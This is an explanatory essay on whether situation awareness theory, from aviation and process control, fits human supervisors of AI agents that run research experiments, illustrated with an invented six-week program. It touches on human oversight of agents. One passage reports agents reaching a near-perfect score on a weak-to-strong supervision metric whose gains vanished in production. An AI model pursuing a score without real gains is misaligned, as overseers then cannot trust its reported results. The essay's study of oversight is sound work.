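# Does Situation Awareness Apply to Slow-Moving Research Programs?

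## What is situation awareness, and what would it be awareness of in a research program?

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of a changing situation that bears on their goals. The phrase comes from military flying, where pilots used it to mean knowing what was going on around the aircraft and what was about to happen. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, built a theory around it. The most widely used version, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, has spread from cockpits to air traffic control, nuclear power plants, anesthesiology and military command. In most of these settings, things can go wrong within minutes, sometimes within seconds.

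Research has usually moved too slowly for people to think of it in terms of situation awareness. A scientist who runs three experiments a month can keep them all in their head. But in AI research, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little help) now set up, run and analyze hundreds of experiments, and the person responsible for the work may see the results late and in bulk. That person also has to keep track of a changing situation, but one that changes over weeks. Endsley's theory may describe their position, or the resemblance may be only superficial.

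### The three levels

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness has three parts: noticing what is present within a "volume of time and space", understanding what it means, and anticipating how it will change in the "near future". *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, still opens its chapter on situation awareness with this definition.

The three levels are easiest to see in air traffic control. Endsley and Rodgers (1994) analyzed the job in detail for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*. A controller might, for example, have three aircraft heading for the same stretch of sky.

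At Level 1, perception, the controller notices the relevant facts: each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, speed and heading, the weather, and what the pilots have asked for. At Level 2, comprehension, the controller puts those facts together and sees what they mean for the goal of keeping aircraft apart. For example, the controller may realize that one aircraft has drifted from its assigned altitude and is now too close to the others. A novice may read the same numbers as an expert and still miss this. At Level 3, projection, the controller anticipates where each aircraft will be in a few minutes, which airspace will be free for a new route, and whether turning one aircraft away will create another conflict elsewhere.

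The line between the second and third levels is not sharp, even in air traffic control. Endsley and Rodgers write of a controller *comprehending* that three aircraft are likely to come too close, and they put an aircraft's "projected time in airspace" under Level 2. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a paper for people who test military systems, puts the same kind of judgment, whether two courses will cross, under Level 3. Controllers can work despite this overlap, and anyone sorting a researcher's knowledge into the three levels may also find that some of it fits in two.

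Situation awareness also doesn't include the decision. Endsley and Rodgers separate the two because a well-trained controller with a wrong picture can make a bad decision, and an inexperienced one can understand exactly what is happening and not know what to do about it. Good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and we can't infer good awareness from a good outcome. This matters a great deal once machines do most of the work, because a research program could then succeed under a supervisor who had no idea what was going on in it.

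### Goals decide which facts matter

Nobody needs to know everything about a situation, so Endsley and Rodgers started from air traffic controllers' goals rather than from the radar screen. They interviewed eight experienced controllers, who were then teaching at the regulator's academy, for an hour and a half each, and replayed one or two real incidents to help them remember. For every major goal, they listed the subgoals, then the decisions each subgoal requires, and then the information each decision requires. The list ranges from an aircraft's fuel and turn rate to the benefits and drawbacks of rerouting it.

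Goals also change which facts matter most from moment to moment. On a clear day the weather drops into the background, but Endsley and Rodgers insist that a controller still needs some awareness of background facts to notice when they become important. They cite a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011, both large passenger jets. The controller had seen the possible conflict but got absorbed in lesser tasks, and neither watched it develop nor mentioned it to the colleague who took over. One of the pilots swerved at the last minute, and the maneuver injured twenty-four people.

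### Knowing engines and knowing this engine

Endsley distinguishes this knowledge of the moment from a *mental model*, which is lasting knowledge of how a kind of system works. Her example is a car engine. A mechanic's mental model covers how engines work in general, such as what the coolant does and why low oil pressure is bad. The mechanic's *situation model* is a picture of the engine's current state, for example that it is running hot. In Endsley's theory, the situation model is situation awareness. The mental model lets the mechanic read a needle on a dial as "running hot" and predict that the engine will seize if they keep driving.

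Writers in the field use these terms loosely. Even Endsley and Rodgers call the controller's picture a "mental model of the situation", but they kept to the distinction in practice. They left rules and procedures off their list of what a controller must stay aware of, because that knowledge is static.

### Research by automated experiment

A research program here means a connected series of experiments whose later steps depend on earlier results. An automated experiment is one that an AI agent sets up, runs or analyzes with little human involvement. When a program's experiments are automated, it can progress a long way without anyone monitoring it.

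In one small case that is already public, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent work for two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gave agents more freedom. They worked on how a weak supervisor can get the best out of a stronger AI model, a stand-in for humans supervising machines smarter than themselves. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude each got a deliberately vague starting direction and a shared forum, then formed hypotheses, designed experiments and analyzed results on their own. The score was the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability that a method could close.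 Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more. The gains vanished when the method went into production. Someone following only the score would have perceived the facts correctly but badly misjudged what they meant.

Those were sprints, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of September 6, gives the fullest figures for research as an organization's daily routine. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown a lot. People still set the research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning was a minimal part of the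 agents' output. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

The agents have not stood still since. In November Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported newer OpenAI figures, by which agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The success rate was 79% for checking on training runs and only about a quarter for complex coding of inference systems, the software that runs a finished model. (The 46% is not an update of September's "more than half". One is a share of all tasks at one length, the other a share of successful tasks at another.)

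A much smaller group, the ZGCM Team (2026), describes a similar division of labor in *ZGCM-1*. The team trained a language model from scratch, with each researcher directing a swarm of agents, and nine core contributors then rated how independently the agents had worked. The ratings were higher for experiments and monitoring than for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgment. So people still make the decisions that require the best understanding of the program, but agents now do the work that used to give researchers that understanding.

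None of OpenAI's September figures show how well people understand what their agents are doing, because they all measure activity. The 3.1 figure is agent running time converted into eight-hour days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research "output", which overstates it, because an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full day. The intervention figure doesn't measure understanding either. A researcher might step in because they saw exactly where the work was going wrong, or because the agent got stuck and asked for a file. A task with no interventions might reflect well-founded confidence or neglect. OpenAI itself says that data of this kind are easy to gather and hard to interpret.

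The 3.1 figure amounts to nearly 25 hours of agent work per eight-hour human day. A researcher who did nothing but follow the agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of their work. In practice, researchers would have less time than that because they have other work to do.

### An invented program

A made-up case will help to keep the argument concrete. **The following program is invented**, and so are all its numbers.

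Agents are looking for a better way to train a small language model. They finish 40 experiments a day for 42 days, 1,680 in all, and choose each day's experiments based on the results so far. One person, the supervisor, is responsible for the program and reviews it once a week, so the review interval is seven days and each of the six reviews covers 280 new results.

Forty results a day is modest compared with the 350 that Karpathy's single agent averaged. Even so, a supervisor who spends a full eight-hour day reviewing all 280 results has about 1 minute 43 seconds for each. If this program found improvements at the same rate as Karpathy's, eight of the 280 would be worth keeping, and the supervisor would have to find those eight or rely on the agents to identify them.

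An experiment finishes every 36 minutes, day and night, but the program's overall direction changes slowly. That direction includes which ideas look promising, which have been abandoned, and what the agents have started to take for granted. It might shift two or three times in six weeks, and it could easily shift on a Wednesday, five days before anyone next looks.

A shift handover in air traffic control is a little like the weekly review. The two controllers go through a briefing with a checklist, and Endsley and Rodgers say that this typically gives the incoming controller enough awareness to do the job. So a person can acquire situation awareness from a report, without having watched the events. But the incoming controller then watches live traffic and will soon see anything the briefing got wrong, whereas the supervisor reads the agents' account and then goes away for a week.

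### Awareness of what?

The controller's situation consists of moving aircraft. In the invented program, the state of the inquiry changes: which methods the agents have tried, which results have held up on a second run, and which line they are following now and why. Whether a given training method helps a given model stays the same from day 1 to day 42. So if a supervisor has situation awareness at all, it has to be awareness of the state of the inquiry.

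Situation awareness also has to include the agents. The National Academies' committee says a human overseer needs to be aware of, among other things, an AI system's status, its current and projected performance, and the information it has. In the invented program, these facts about the agents are easy to confuse with the findings. "No improvement from method B" may mean that method B doesn't work, or that the agent testing it made a mistake in the code.

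In a research program, as in the control room, a supervisor's goals determine which information is part of the situation. A supervisor who only wants the fastest training recipe can skim most of the 280 results to find the fastest ones. One who wants to know why the recipe works also needs the failures, since a method that fails where it should have succeeded may be the most informative result of the week.

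The engine example fits research less well. A controller isn't there to learn new aerodynamics during a shift, but a researcher is there to find out how something works. Suppose an experiment on day 12 shows that a method helps small models and hurts larger ones. The result belongs in the supervisor's situation model because it is news about where the program stands. It also belongs in the mental model because it is lasting knowledge about how models train, and it changes how the supervisor should read every later result. The committee noticed a milder version of this overlap in teams of people and AI systems. Who does which job used to be settled background knowledge, but it becomes part of situation awareness once people and machines swap jobs as they work. The purpose of research is to move knowledge the other way, from the situation model to the mental model.

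### Four things that could transfer

A supervisor is responsible for a research program that agents run, sees it once per review interval, and has time to think at each review. Whether Endsley's theory applies to this supervisor is four questions, which can have different answers. Does the theory correctly describe what the supervisor knows? Does it explain how they lose track of the program? Does it provide a way to test whether they have lost track? Does it help anyone prevent this? The field has not settled these questions, and in 2022 the National Academies' committee asked for research on human awareness of AI systems at "various timescales". The answers depend partly on whether "near future" in the definition of situation awareness can stretch to weeks, and partly on whether another theory of understanding would do these things better.

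The vocabulary is the easiest part of situation awareness to carry over to research and the least useful on its own, because almost any knowledge can be divided into what someone noticed, what they made of it and what they expect next. The three levels are useful in research only if sorting a supervisor's knowledge this way exposes a gap that would otherwise stay hidden.

The *psychological mechanisms* are claims that people lose track because they fix on the wrong thing, have too much to take in at once, or spend too long watching a machine that rarely fails. Much of the evidence comes from people working at live displays. A supervisor who has an afternoon to review a week's results might lose track for quite different reasons.

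The best-known measure of situation awareness is the freeze probe, in which a researcher stops a simulation, hides the displays and asks the person what is going on. It is unclear what hiding the displays would mean for someone who normally works from written notes.

The *design advice*, such as arranging information around the person's goals, might work even where the psychology differs. For example, a handover checklist could help a supervisor who forgets things for different reasons than a controller does. But the checklist could fail even if the reasons are the same, because someone has to write it in advance and the program's focus may have changed by week four.

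## Does the theory itself limit situation awareness to fast tasks?

Endsley's definition of situation awareness specifies no length of time, even for the "near future". The fullest version of the theory, Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, covers decision making "in a variety of domains". The only condition on time in its title is the word "dynamic", which means the situation has to change but can change at any speed.

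Endsley's phrase "volume of time and space" means that people limit what they track by how far away something is and how soon it will affect their goals, though the phrase sounds narrower, like a block of sky around an aircraft. A thunderstorm three hours away matters to someone planning tonight's flights but hardly at all to a pilot about to land. The time limit also applies to a research program, although distance has no obvious counterpart there. A supervisor who must decide by Friday whether to try a method on a larger model needs to know what is likely to happen by Friday, while one planning next month's computing budget has to look a month ahead.

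### What Endsley says about time

Endsley treats time as part of what a person is aware of. People need to know how long they have before something happens or before they must act. A controller who sees that two aircraft will come too close also needs to know whether that will happen in one minute or six. In the invented program, if agents start in a wrong direction on a Wednesday, they run 200 more experiments before the next review, about 12% of the program's total. The supervisor needs some idea of whether the program can absorb a loss of that size.

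The rate of change is also part of the situation, because it lets people project what will happen next. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a controller who knows its speed and heading can work out where it will be. Suppose the supervisor knows that the agents' best method so far trains the model 6% faster than the original. If the gains came as three percentage points in the first week, two in the second and one in the third, the agents may be running out of improvements. If all six came last week, the agents may have just found a promising approach.

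Endsley adds that the situation keeps changing, so a person's awareness has to change with it or become outdated and wrong.

Situation awareness depends on how fast the situation changes compared with how often the person looks and how soon they have to act, not on the absolute speed of the task. Endsley lists maintenance, education and weather forecasting among the fields where people study situation awareness, and a forecaster's near future is often several days long. The list shows how widely she meant the theory to apply, but we need studies of people in slower jobs to tell whether it works in those fields.

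Part of the theory does seem to be built for fast work, though. Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on awareness, and says people get around them with mental models and goal-directed behavior. An operator with six seconds to read a display will hit those limits constantly, while a supervisor with an afternoon and a notepad may hit them less often or in other ways. So the definition can apply to work that takes weeks, even if some of the explanation behind it can't.

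### Slow facts and static facts

The distinction between awareness of an evolving situation and static knowledge in long-term memory matters more here than any number of seconds. The psychologist Christopher Wickens made this distinction in his 2002 overview, *Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation*, much as Endsley separates the situation model from the mental model.

Wickens also divided a pilot's awareness into three kinds: where the aircraft is, what its automated systems are doing, and which tasks are waiting. The last two apply to a research program, because a supervisor has to know what the agents are doing and which checks and decisions are outstanding. A research program has no equivalent of the aircraft's position in space.

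The boundary doesn't seem to exclude slow programs, even though a fact that stays the same for ten days looks static to anyone who checks it during that time. Aviation has slow facts too, and pilots get into trouble when they lose track of them. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew landing at San Francisco late at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off, and pulled up at the last moment. The airport had closed one of two parallel runways for the night, and the pilots mistook the open runway for the closed one and the taxiway for the open runway.

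The notice about the closure was on page 8 of a 27-page package that the crew received before the flight. The captain told investigators he had seen it, but he evidently didn't have it in mind on the approach. The closure was part of the situation even though it wasn't changing from second to second, because it made that night different from other nights and the crew's goal depended on it.

This suggests that a fact belongs to the situation if it could have changed since the person last had reason to rely on it, and if the change would matter to their goals. Which method is ahead in the invented program meets both conditions, even if the lead changes only a few times in six weeks. The basic arithmetic of training a neural network is excluded because it doesn't change. A finding that has become background, such as the day-12 result about small and large models, can become part of the situation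 again if someone finds a bug in the code behind it.

### Memory and the frozen simulator

*Working memory* is what a person can hold in mind and use at once, such as a phone number while dialing it. It holds only a few items, often put at about four, and they fade quickly unless the person keeps repeating them. In a 1959 experiment, Lloyd and Margaret Peterson gave people three consonants to remember, then had them count backward to keep them from repeating the letters. After 18 seconds, people could recall all three only about a tenth of the time. *Long-term memory* holds far more and can keep it for years, but a person has to recall a memory before they can use it.

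Situation awareness can outlast working memory. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, also from 1995, tested the freeze probe, in which a simulation stops, the screens go dark, and pilots answer questions one after another, some of them minutes later. Experienced pilots could still report the situation after five to six minutes, with no sign that their memory of it had decayed. If situation awareness existed only in working memory, they would have lost most of it within half a minute, and the concept would be hard to extend to a program that someone reviews once a week.

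That is about twenty times as long as the Petersons' 18 seconds, though remembering a battle differs greatly from remembering three consonants. The pilots had most likely stored much of the situation in long-term memory while they flew. Endsley (2015) replied to two decades of criticism by arguing that the model had been misunderstood, and she used the five-to-six-minute finding as her evidence that awareness isn't confined to working memory.

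Six minutes is a long time in air combat but very short in a six-week program, so finding no decay over six minutes is little evidence about a week. The freeze also stopped events, which don't stop between reviews in a research program. The pilots had to remember the situation at the moment of the freeze, so they could forget it, but their knowledge couldn't go out of date however long they took to answer.

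Another study of pilots suggests that experience changes which kind of memory matters. *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* tested how well working-memory capacity and skill at *long-term working memory* predicted performance on tests of flight awareness. Long-term working memory is an expert's ability to store details in long-term memory in an organized way and keep in mind only the cues that bring them back. Spatial working-memory capacity was the best predictor for novices, while spatial long-term working memory mattered more for experts.

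The tests measured the same thing in novice and expert pilots, and nobody would say the experts lacked situation awareness because they relied on a different kind of memory. So awareness that a supervisor keeps in long-term memory can still be situation awareness.

However, expertise may help a supervisor less than it helps a pilot. Experts retain new details well when the details fit patterns they already know. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could reconstruct far more of a position from a real game than a novice could, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. A pilot on a thousandth flight sees mostly familiar patterns. A research program exists to produce new results, and even an experienced supervisor will find those hardest to retain.

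In *Situation Awareness*, a commentary that strongly endorses the concept, Wickens (2015) linked the two kinds of memory to the "bandwidth of change", an engineering term for how fast a signal varies. People have to check a signal more often when it varies faster. In the 1960s John Senders, an engineer who studied how people watch instruments, found that they do look more often at dials that move faster, but they check the slow dials more than necessary and the fast ones too little.

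The kind of memory might depend on bandwidth because there is no point committing an altitude to long-term memory if it will change in ten seconds, whereas a fact that usually lasts ten days is worth learning. On this view, awareness relies less on working memory and more on long-term memory as the situation slows, but it is still situation awareness at any speed.

### Does a notebook count?

A supervisor also keeps much of the program outside their head, in notes, charts and the agents' reports. Critics of Endsley have argued that operators do the same. According to the *situated* view of situation awareness, people keep only a partial picture in mind and look up the rest on their displays when they need it. Endsley discusses this view in her 2015 reply and holds that her model can accommodate what people actually do.

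The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people believe facts they aren't thinking about. If so, a supervisor's notes could be part of what the supervisor knows.

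Even on this generous view, most of the records in the invented program wouldn't count. Clark and Chalmers required that Otto always have the notebook with him, consult it easily and trust it automatically. They also suggested that he must have consciously accepted each entry at some point. A supervisor's own summary of week two might meet those conditions, but a log that agents wrote on Wednesday would not, because the supervisor has never opened it.

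The Air Canada case gives a more practical reason to say no. The runway closure was in the crew's papers, and the captain had read the notice, but nothing brought it to mind when the runway lights looked wrong. Situation awareness allows people to notice that something doesn't fit, and a fact in a notebook can't help them do that until they have a reason to open the notebook. A fact in long-term memory doesn't help either if it never comes to mind, but seeing something related can bring it back without a deliberate search.

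Good notes let a supervisor *regain* situation awareness quickly, as a handover briefing does for an incoming controller. How much awareness the supervisor needs between readings depends on when they have to act. If they make every decision at the weekly review, after reading the notes, they may not need much. But if an agent asks between reviews for permission to drop a line of work, the supervisor has to answer from memory or stop and read the notes.

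In either case, the supervisor is relying on a picture of the program from the last review, and the program has changed since then.

### The same arithmetic at two speeds

We can estimate how quickly such a picture goes out of date. If a fact changes at random, with an average time *m* between changes, the chance that it hasn't changed after a time *T* is e^(−*T*/*m*).

The formula comes from multiplying many small chances. If something changes once every ten days on average, it has roughly a 10% chance of changing on any given day and a 90% chance of staying the same. The chance that it stays the same for seven days is then 0.9^7, or about 48%. Dividing the week into hours, then minutes, makes the estimate more accurate, and it approaches e^(−0.7), or about 50%.

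The inputs in this table are invented. The cockpit fact might be the altitude a controller has assigned to a nearby aircraft, and the program fact might be which method is ahead.

| Fact | Changes on average every | Time since last look | Chance it hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit fact | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 85% |
| Program fact | 10 days | 7 days | 50% |
| Cockpit fact | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | 50% |
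| Program fact | 10 days | 40 hours | 85% |

The program fact changes 14,400 times more slowly than the cockpit fact, but the supervisor who checks once a week is worse informed than the pilot who looks every ten seconds. The pilot would have to go 42 seconds between looks to be as badly informed as the supervisor, and the supervisor would have to check every 40 hours to be as well informed as the pilot. Only the ratio of *T* to *m* affects the result, so a supervisor who checks too rarely can have outdated information even about a slow program.

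The problem gets worse when a judgment depends on several facts, as comprehension usually does. If a decision depends on three facts that change independently, each at the rate in the table, the chance that none has changed is 61% for the pilot after ten seconds and 12% for the supervisor after a week. Facts that change more slowly are more likely to still be true. If the invented program's overall direction shifts two or three times in six weeks, there is a 61% to 72% chance that it hasn't shifted since the last review.

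The formula covers only changes that nobody can predict. The long-range radars that controllers have traditionally relied on sweep past each aircraft only about once every 12 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 480 knots moves 1.6 nautical miles in that time. The controller still knows roughly where it is, because aircraft mostly continue along their course, and the usual minimum separation of five nautical miles leaves some room for error. Endsley counts the rate of change as part of awareness because it makes this kind of prediction possible. A supervisor who could predict the agents' next steps could also go longer between reviews without losing track, but those steps are harder to predict when the agents choose each day's experiments from the latest results.

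The formula also assumes that nobody tells the supervisor about a change. If an agent sent a message whenever a different method took the lead, the supervisor could know within minutes, whatever the review interval. But this works only for changes that the agents recognize and that someone thought to ask them to report. An agent that has started taking a wrong assumption for granted is unlikely to report it.

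The speed of a task still matters in one respect, because forgetting doesn't slow down to match it. A pilot who looks away for 42 seconds and a supervisor who looks away for a week have equally outdated facts, but the supervisor has also had a week to forget them. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much less work it took to relearn them later. Relearning took about a third less work after one day and about a quarter less after six days, so most of the forgetting happened on the first day. People remember meaningful material much better than nonsense syllables, and a supervisor's notes would make up for some of the loss.

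If forgetting in research follows a similar curve, reviewing the invented program every day would do little to prevent it, because most of the loss would happen before the next day's review. Daily reviews would do far more to keep the supervisor up to date. They would raise from 50% to 90% the chance that the program fact has not changed since the last review.

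## What happened when the concept was applied to slower work?

Researchers first applied situation awareness to slower work in the control rooms of process plants, such as nuclear power stations, oil refineries and chemical works. Operators there watch many temperatures, pressures and flows and step in when one goes wrong. A pressure may drift for an hour before it matters. Researchers had begun this work by the mid-1990s, and they had to rewrite the questions to make the concept fit.

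### From positions to trends

In 1995 David Hogg and colleagues at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research program in Norway, adapted the freeze probe for control rooms. Fighter pilots had to say where the other aircraft were, while operators had to say whether a temperature had recently risen, fallen or held steady, how it compared with its normal value, and which way it would go over the next few minutes.

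Endsley's definition doesn't mention the past or a system's normal state. Her theory can include both, since she counts the rate of change as part of the situation, but operators of slow systems depend on them far more than pilots do. For example, a coolant temperature of 300 degrees might be fine if it has been steady all day but alarming if it was 290 ten minutes ago.

Nathan Lau, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning went further in 2013, arguing that rival accounts of situation awareness differ partly because they are based on different kinds of work. Endsley's early research dealt with fighter pilots, whose situation is mostly outside the aircraft and includes opponents trying to surprise them. Process plant operators mainly need to be aware of the plant itself, which is largely closed to the outside world, though the tsunami that crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was an exception.

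Lau and his colleagues started from field observations of operators. In a well-known study from 2000, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth and colleagues watched people monitor two nuclear plants during normal operation. The hard part was working out which of many odd readings deserved a closer look, not spotting one subtle abnormal reading while everything else was quiet. The operators had invented ways to make important readings stand out and to leave themselves reminders on the control panel. A supervisor with 280 new results to review would probably have similar trouble deciding which ones to examine closely.

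Lau and his colleagues used the term *Process Overview* for what an operator knows from monitoring the plant. They separately studied how well operators understand a disturbance once they start diagnosing it and how well they judge their own knowledge. This divides situation awareness by the kind of work someone is doing, rather than by level as Endsley does.

### How Process Overview performed

The Process Overview Measure still asks operators questions about the plant, but its designers changed how the questions are chosen and the answers scored. People who know the process pick the changes that matter in a given scenario. Each change has to be visible on the operators' displays, show up on a plot, be large compared with ordinary fluctuation and reflect the main trend. For questions about the past and future, it also has to fit into an interval of about three minutes. The designers pointed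 out that people remember time by events rather than by the clock, so they can recall what happened after a pump failed more easily than what happened fifteen minutes ago.

Questions about the future were the hardest to score, because the operators' own actions affect the answer. If an operator predicts that the pressure will rise and then opens a valve to stop it, the prediction was good even though the pressure never rose. Researchers can run the scenario again with nobody intervening and score the predictions against the result. But this works only for questions asked at the end of a scenario, when the operators can no longer affect anything. Even then, researchers may need an expert to interpret a very slow change, such as a gradual rise in reactor power.

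The team tried the measure in two experiments on full-scale simulators, which compared very different ways of running a plant, including traditional and untraditional staffing. Scores changed with the working conditions in ways that were consistent with the experiments' other results, and the experts who supplied the answers agreed with each other well enough. One comparison of the staffing arrangements gave only weak statistical evidence, with *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.1, meaning that if staffing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5% to 10% of the time.

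The simulator experiments are decent evidence that awareness of a slower system can be measured. They are also the best evidence that the concept is useful for more than labeling, because awareness changed when the researchers changed part of the work. But they were still simulations, and the questions covered changes lasting about three minutes. In the invented program, where an experiment finishes every 36 minutes, a random three-minute interval would contain a new result only one time in twelve.

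Other nuclear studies have a similar limit. In a study published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland worked through simulated scenarios, four in a conventional plant and four in an advanced one. The researchers measured situation awareness repeatedly during each scenario. These measurements show how performance changes within a session, but the crews didn't have to keep track of the plant from one week to the next. Kling, Liinasuo and Karanta, writing for the Finnish research institute VTT, note a similar limit in methods for estimating human error at nuclear plants, most of which were developed for a reactor at full power, where operators are well trained in the actions they need to take and usually have less than an hour to act.

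Even a different job in the same plant can require a new measure of situation awareness. Mitacs' *Situation Awareness in Process Control Field Operations* describes a plan by the University of Toronto and Cameco, a Canadian uranium company, to adapt the Process Overview Measure for field operators, who walk around the plant checking equipment. They work in the same plant as the control room operators but don't have the same displays. If the measure needs more research before it can be used with field operators, it will surely need more before it can be used with a research program.

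### Is the occupation the right thing to compare?

*Situation awareness systems, states and processes* (2015), a paper that tries to bring the competing accounts together, analyzes four simulated sessions of air traffic control. It concludes that features typical of an occupation may not be typical of every situation in it. Controllers, for example, don't spend the whole day resolving urgent conflicts. This is a good objection to the domain-of-origin argument, which suggests that a theory built around pilots will fit researchers badly.

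This seems right to me-

- a research program has fast moments too. If an agent in the invented program is about to overwrite a week of data, whoever notices has minutes to stop it, and their position is much like a pilot's. The weekly review is a different situation, even though the same person is responsible for both. So it makes more sense to ask which situations in a research program resemble those that researchers have studied than to ask whether research resembles flying.

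Weather forecasters often look days ahead, but some of the clearest work on their situation awareness concerns storms that are minutes away, so an occupation's usual speed can be misleading. In an experiment published in 2015, twelve forecasters from the US National Weather Service worked through past hail and wind storms. Half had radar images that updated about once a minute, and the other half had images that updated about every five minutes. The median warning came 21.5 minutes ahead with the faster radar and 17.3 minutes ahead with the slower one.

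The researchers later sorted the forecasters' accounts of their thinking into perception (Level 1), comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3). A forecaster might notice a core of heavy precipitation high in the storm, recognize that the storm was strengthening, and then expect hail at the ground. Sorting the accounts this way helped describe how they used the extra images. But the experiment varied the radar, not the forecasters' awareness, so the 4.2 minutes are evidence that fresher data helps and only indirect evidence for the theory.

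### When the situation outlasts the shift

A slow situation often continues after the person watching it has gone home, so the next person depends on what the last one wrote down or said.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. *Effective Shift Handover*, a paper hosted by Honeywell, which sells control systems, lists a failure to log information and an informal, unstructured handover among the contributing causes. The night shift had partly filled a distillation tower about 170 feet high and then stopped. The day shift's control room operator had little more than a one-line log entry to go on, and the crew pumped in more liquid for hours while almost none came out. The tower's level instrument showed the liquid slowly falling when it was rising toward the top.

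A freeze probe during the night shift might have found nothing wrong, because the night operator knew what he had done. The knowledge got lost between two people, and no test of one person during one session would have caught that. The falling trend made matters worse, because operators of slow systems rely on trends, and a faulty one can reassure them for hours.

Better records would help the supervisor of the invented program, as they would have helped the day shift at Texas City. But someone at a refinery can compare the log with the correct procedure for starting up a tower, whereas no such procedure exists for a new line of research.

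### Plans as a substitute for prediction

The near future can mean different lengths of time to people working on the same emergency. Henrik Artman and Christofer Garbis observed in 1998 that staff at the back end of an emergency response worked on a different time scale from those at the front line. A firefighter needs to know what the fire will do next, while someone at headquarters may need to know whether there will be enough crews tonight.

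People can sometimes project well over longer periods. In a crisis exercise that Jonas Lundberg and colleagues described in 2012, participants realized that a power failure would eventually affect the wastewater system, and they moved generators to key places before it did. They could do this because engineers know that wastewater pumps need electricity. The exercise shows that people can use Level 3 projection to follow a chain of consequences, at least when the links are familiar.

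Military commanders face situations that are both slow and hard to predict. In David Bryant's 2006 model of command, they deal with this by relying on the plan. They critique the plan, explore what is happening, compare the two and adapt, in a repeating loop. The commander has a picture of how the operation is supposed to unfold and a set of *indicators*, which are signs of whether it is unfolding that way. For example, if the plan requires a supply column to cross a river by Thursday, a report on Wednesday that the bridge is down is a sign of trouble.

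The three levels still apply, but they involve different work. Perception means collecting reports on the indicators, and comprehension means judging how far events have departed from the plan. Much of the projection happened earlier, when the staff wrote the plan. *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* points out that the commander projects the current situation forward and also compares it with what the plan projected.

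This proposal describes how command works, but by itself it doesn't show that commanders who follow it are more aware. A research supervisor could easily copy it by writing down each week what they expect to see by the next review. But indicators reveal only the departures that someone thought to look for, and people can keep a plan for too long after the evidence has turned against it. Unlike a commander, who wants the plan to work, a good research supervisor should often be pleased to discover that it was wrong.

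### Ten thousand jobs in a month

The closest match in length to the invented program is a refueling outage, when a nuclear plant shuts down to replace some of its fuel and carry out maintenance. US outages usually last 20 to 30 days, according to the Idaho National Laboratory report *Development of Improved Graphical Displays for an Advanced Outage Control Center* (St. Germain, Farris and Thomas, 2015). A running plant can earn $1 million to $1.5 million a day, so managers badly want to finish on time.

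In a typical outage, they have more than 10,000 activities to follow besides the *critical path*, the chain of jobs that determines the earliest possible finish. St. Germain and Hugo (2016) call these other activities bulk work in *Development of an Overview Display to Allow Advanced Outage Control Center Management*. Spread over 20 to 30 days, they come to at least 330 to 500 a day, roughly ten times as many as the invented program's experiments.

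In 2015 most plants kept track of all this with tools that would have been familiar decades earlier. Planners wrote the master schedule months ahead, and staff typically printed the latest version at the start of each shift, so the printout was a full shift old by the end. Runners carried paper requests for approval, and someone had to keep checking whether the information on the whiteboards was still true.

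Small delays also made it hard to know when people would be needed. Some maintenance jobs have to stop at a fixed point for an inspector, but when the crew gets there depends on how the job goes. The inspector may therefore arrive early and have to wait, or arrive late and hold everyone up. St. Germain and colleagues proposed linking electronic work instructions to automatic alerts, so that an inspector might get a message half an hour before the crew was ready, without a manager having to remember to send it.

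St. Germain and Hugo then used the three levels to design a dashboard for the people running the outage. They argued that good awareness requires knowing how the outage is going, how it normally goes, how the two differ, what has happened so far and what is likely to happen next. Hogg's team used a similar list for control rooms, but here the "process" is a month of work by hundreds of people.

The dashboard compares the current outage with the baseline plan, using a curve that shows how much work should remain on each day. It also compares the outage with the plant's best, average and worst previous ones. For example (with invented numbers), if crews have completed 4,500 activities by day 10 and the historical average for day 10 is 5,000, the ratio is 0.9. Ratios like this feed into a chart of how confident managers can be of finishing on time.

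Every outage turns up unplanned jobs, such as repairing a valve that proves to be damaged once someone opens it. The dashboard adds a forecast of these jobs to the total. It estimates the finish date from how long the remaining number of jobs would have taken in the past, rather than extending today's progress in a straight line. Nobody can predict which valve will be damaged, but if a plant has been through many outages, they give a fair idea of how many unplanned jobs to expect.

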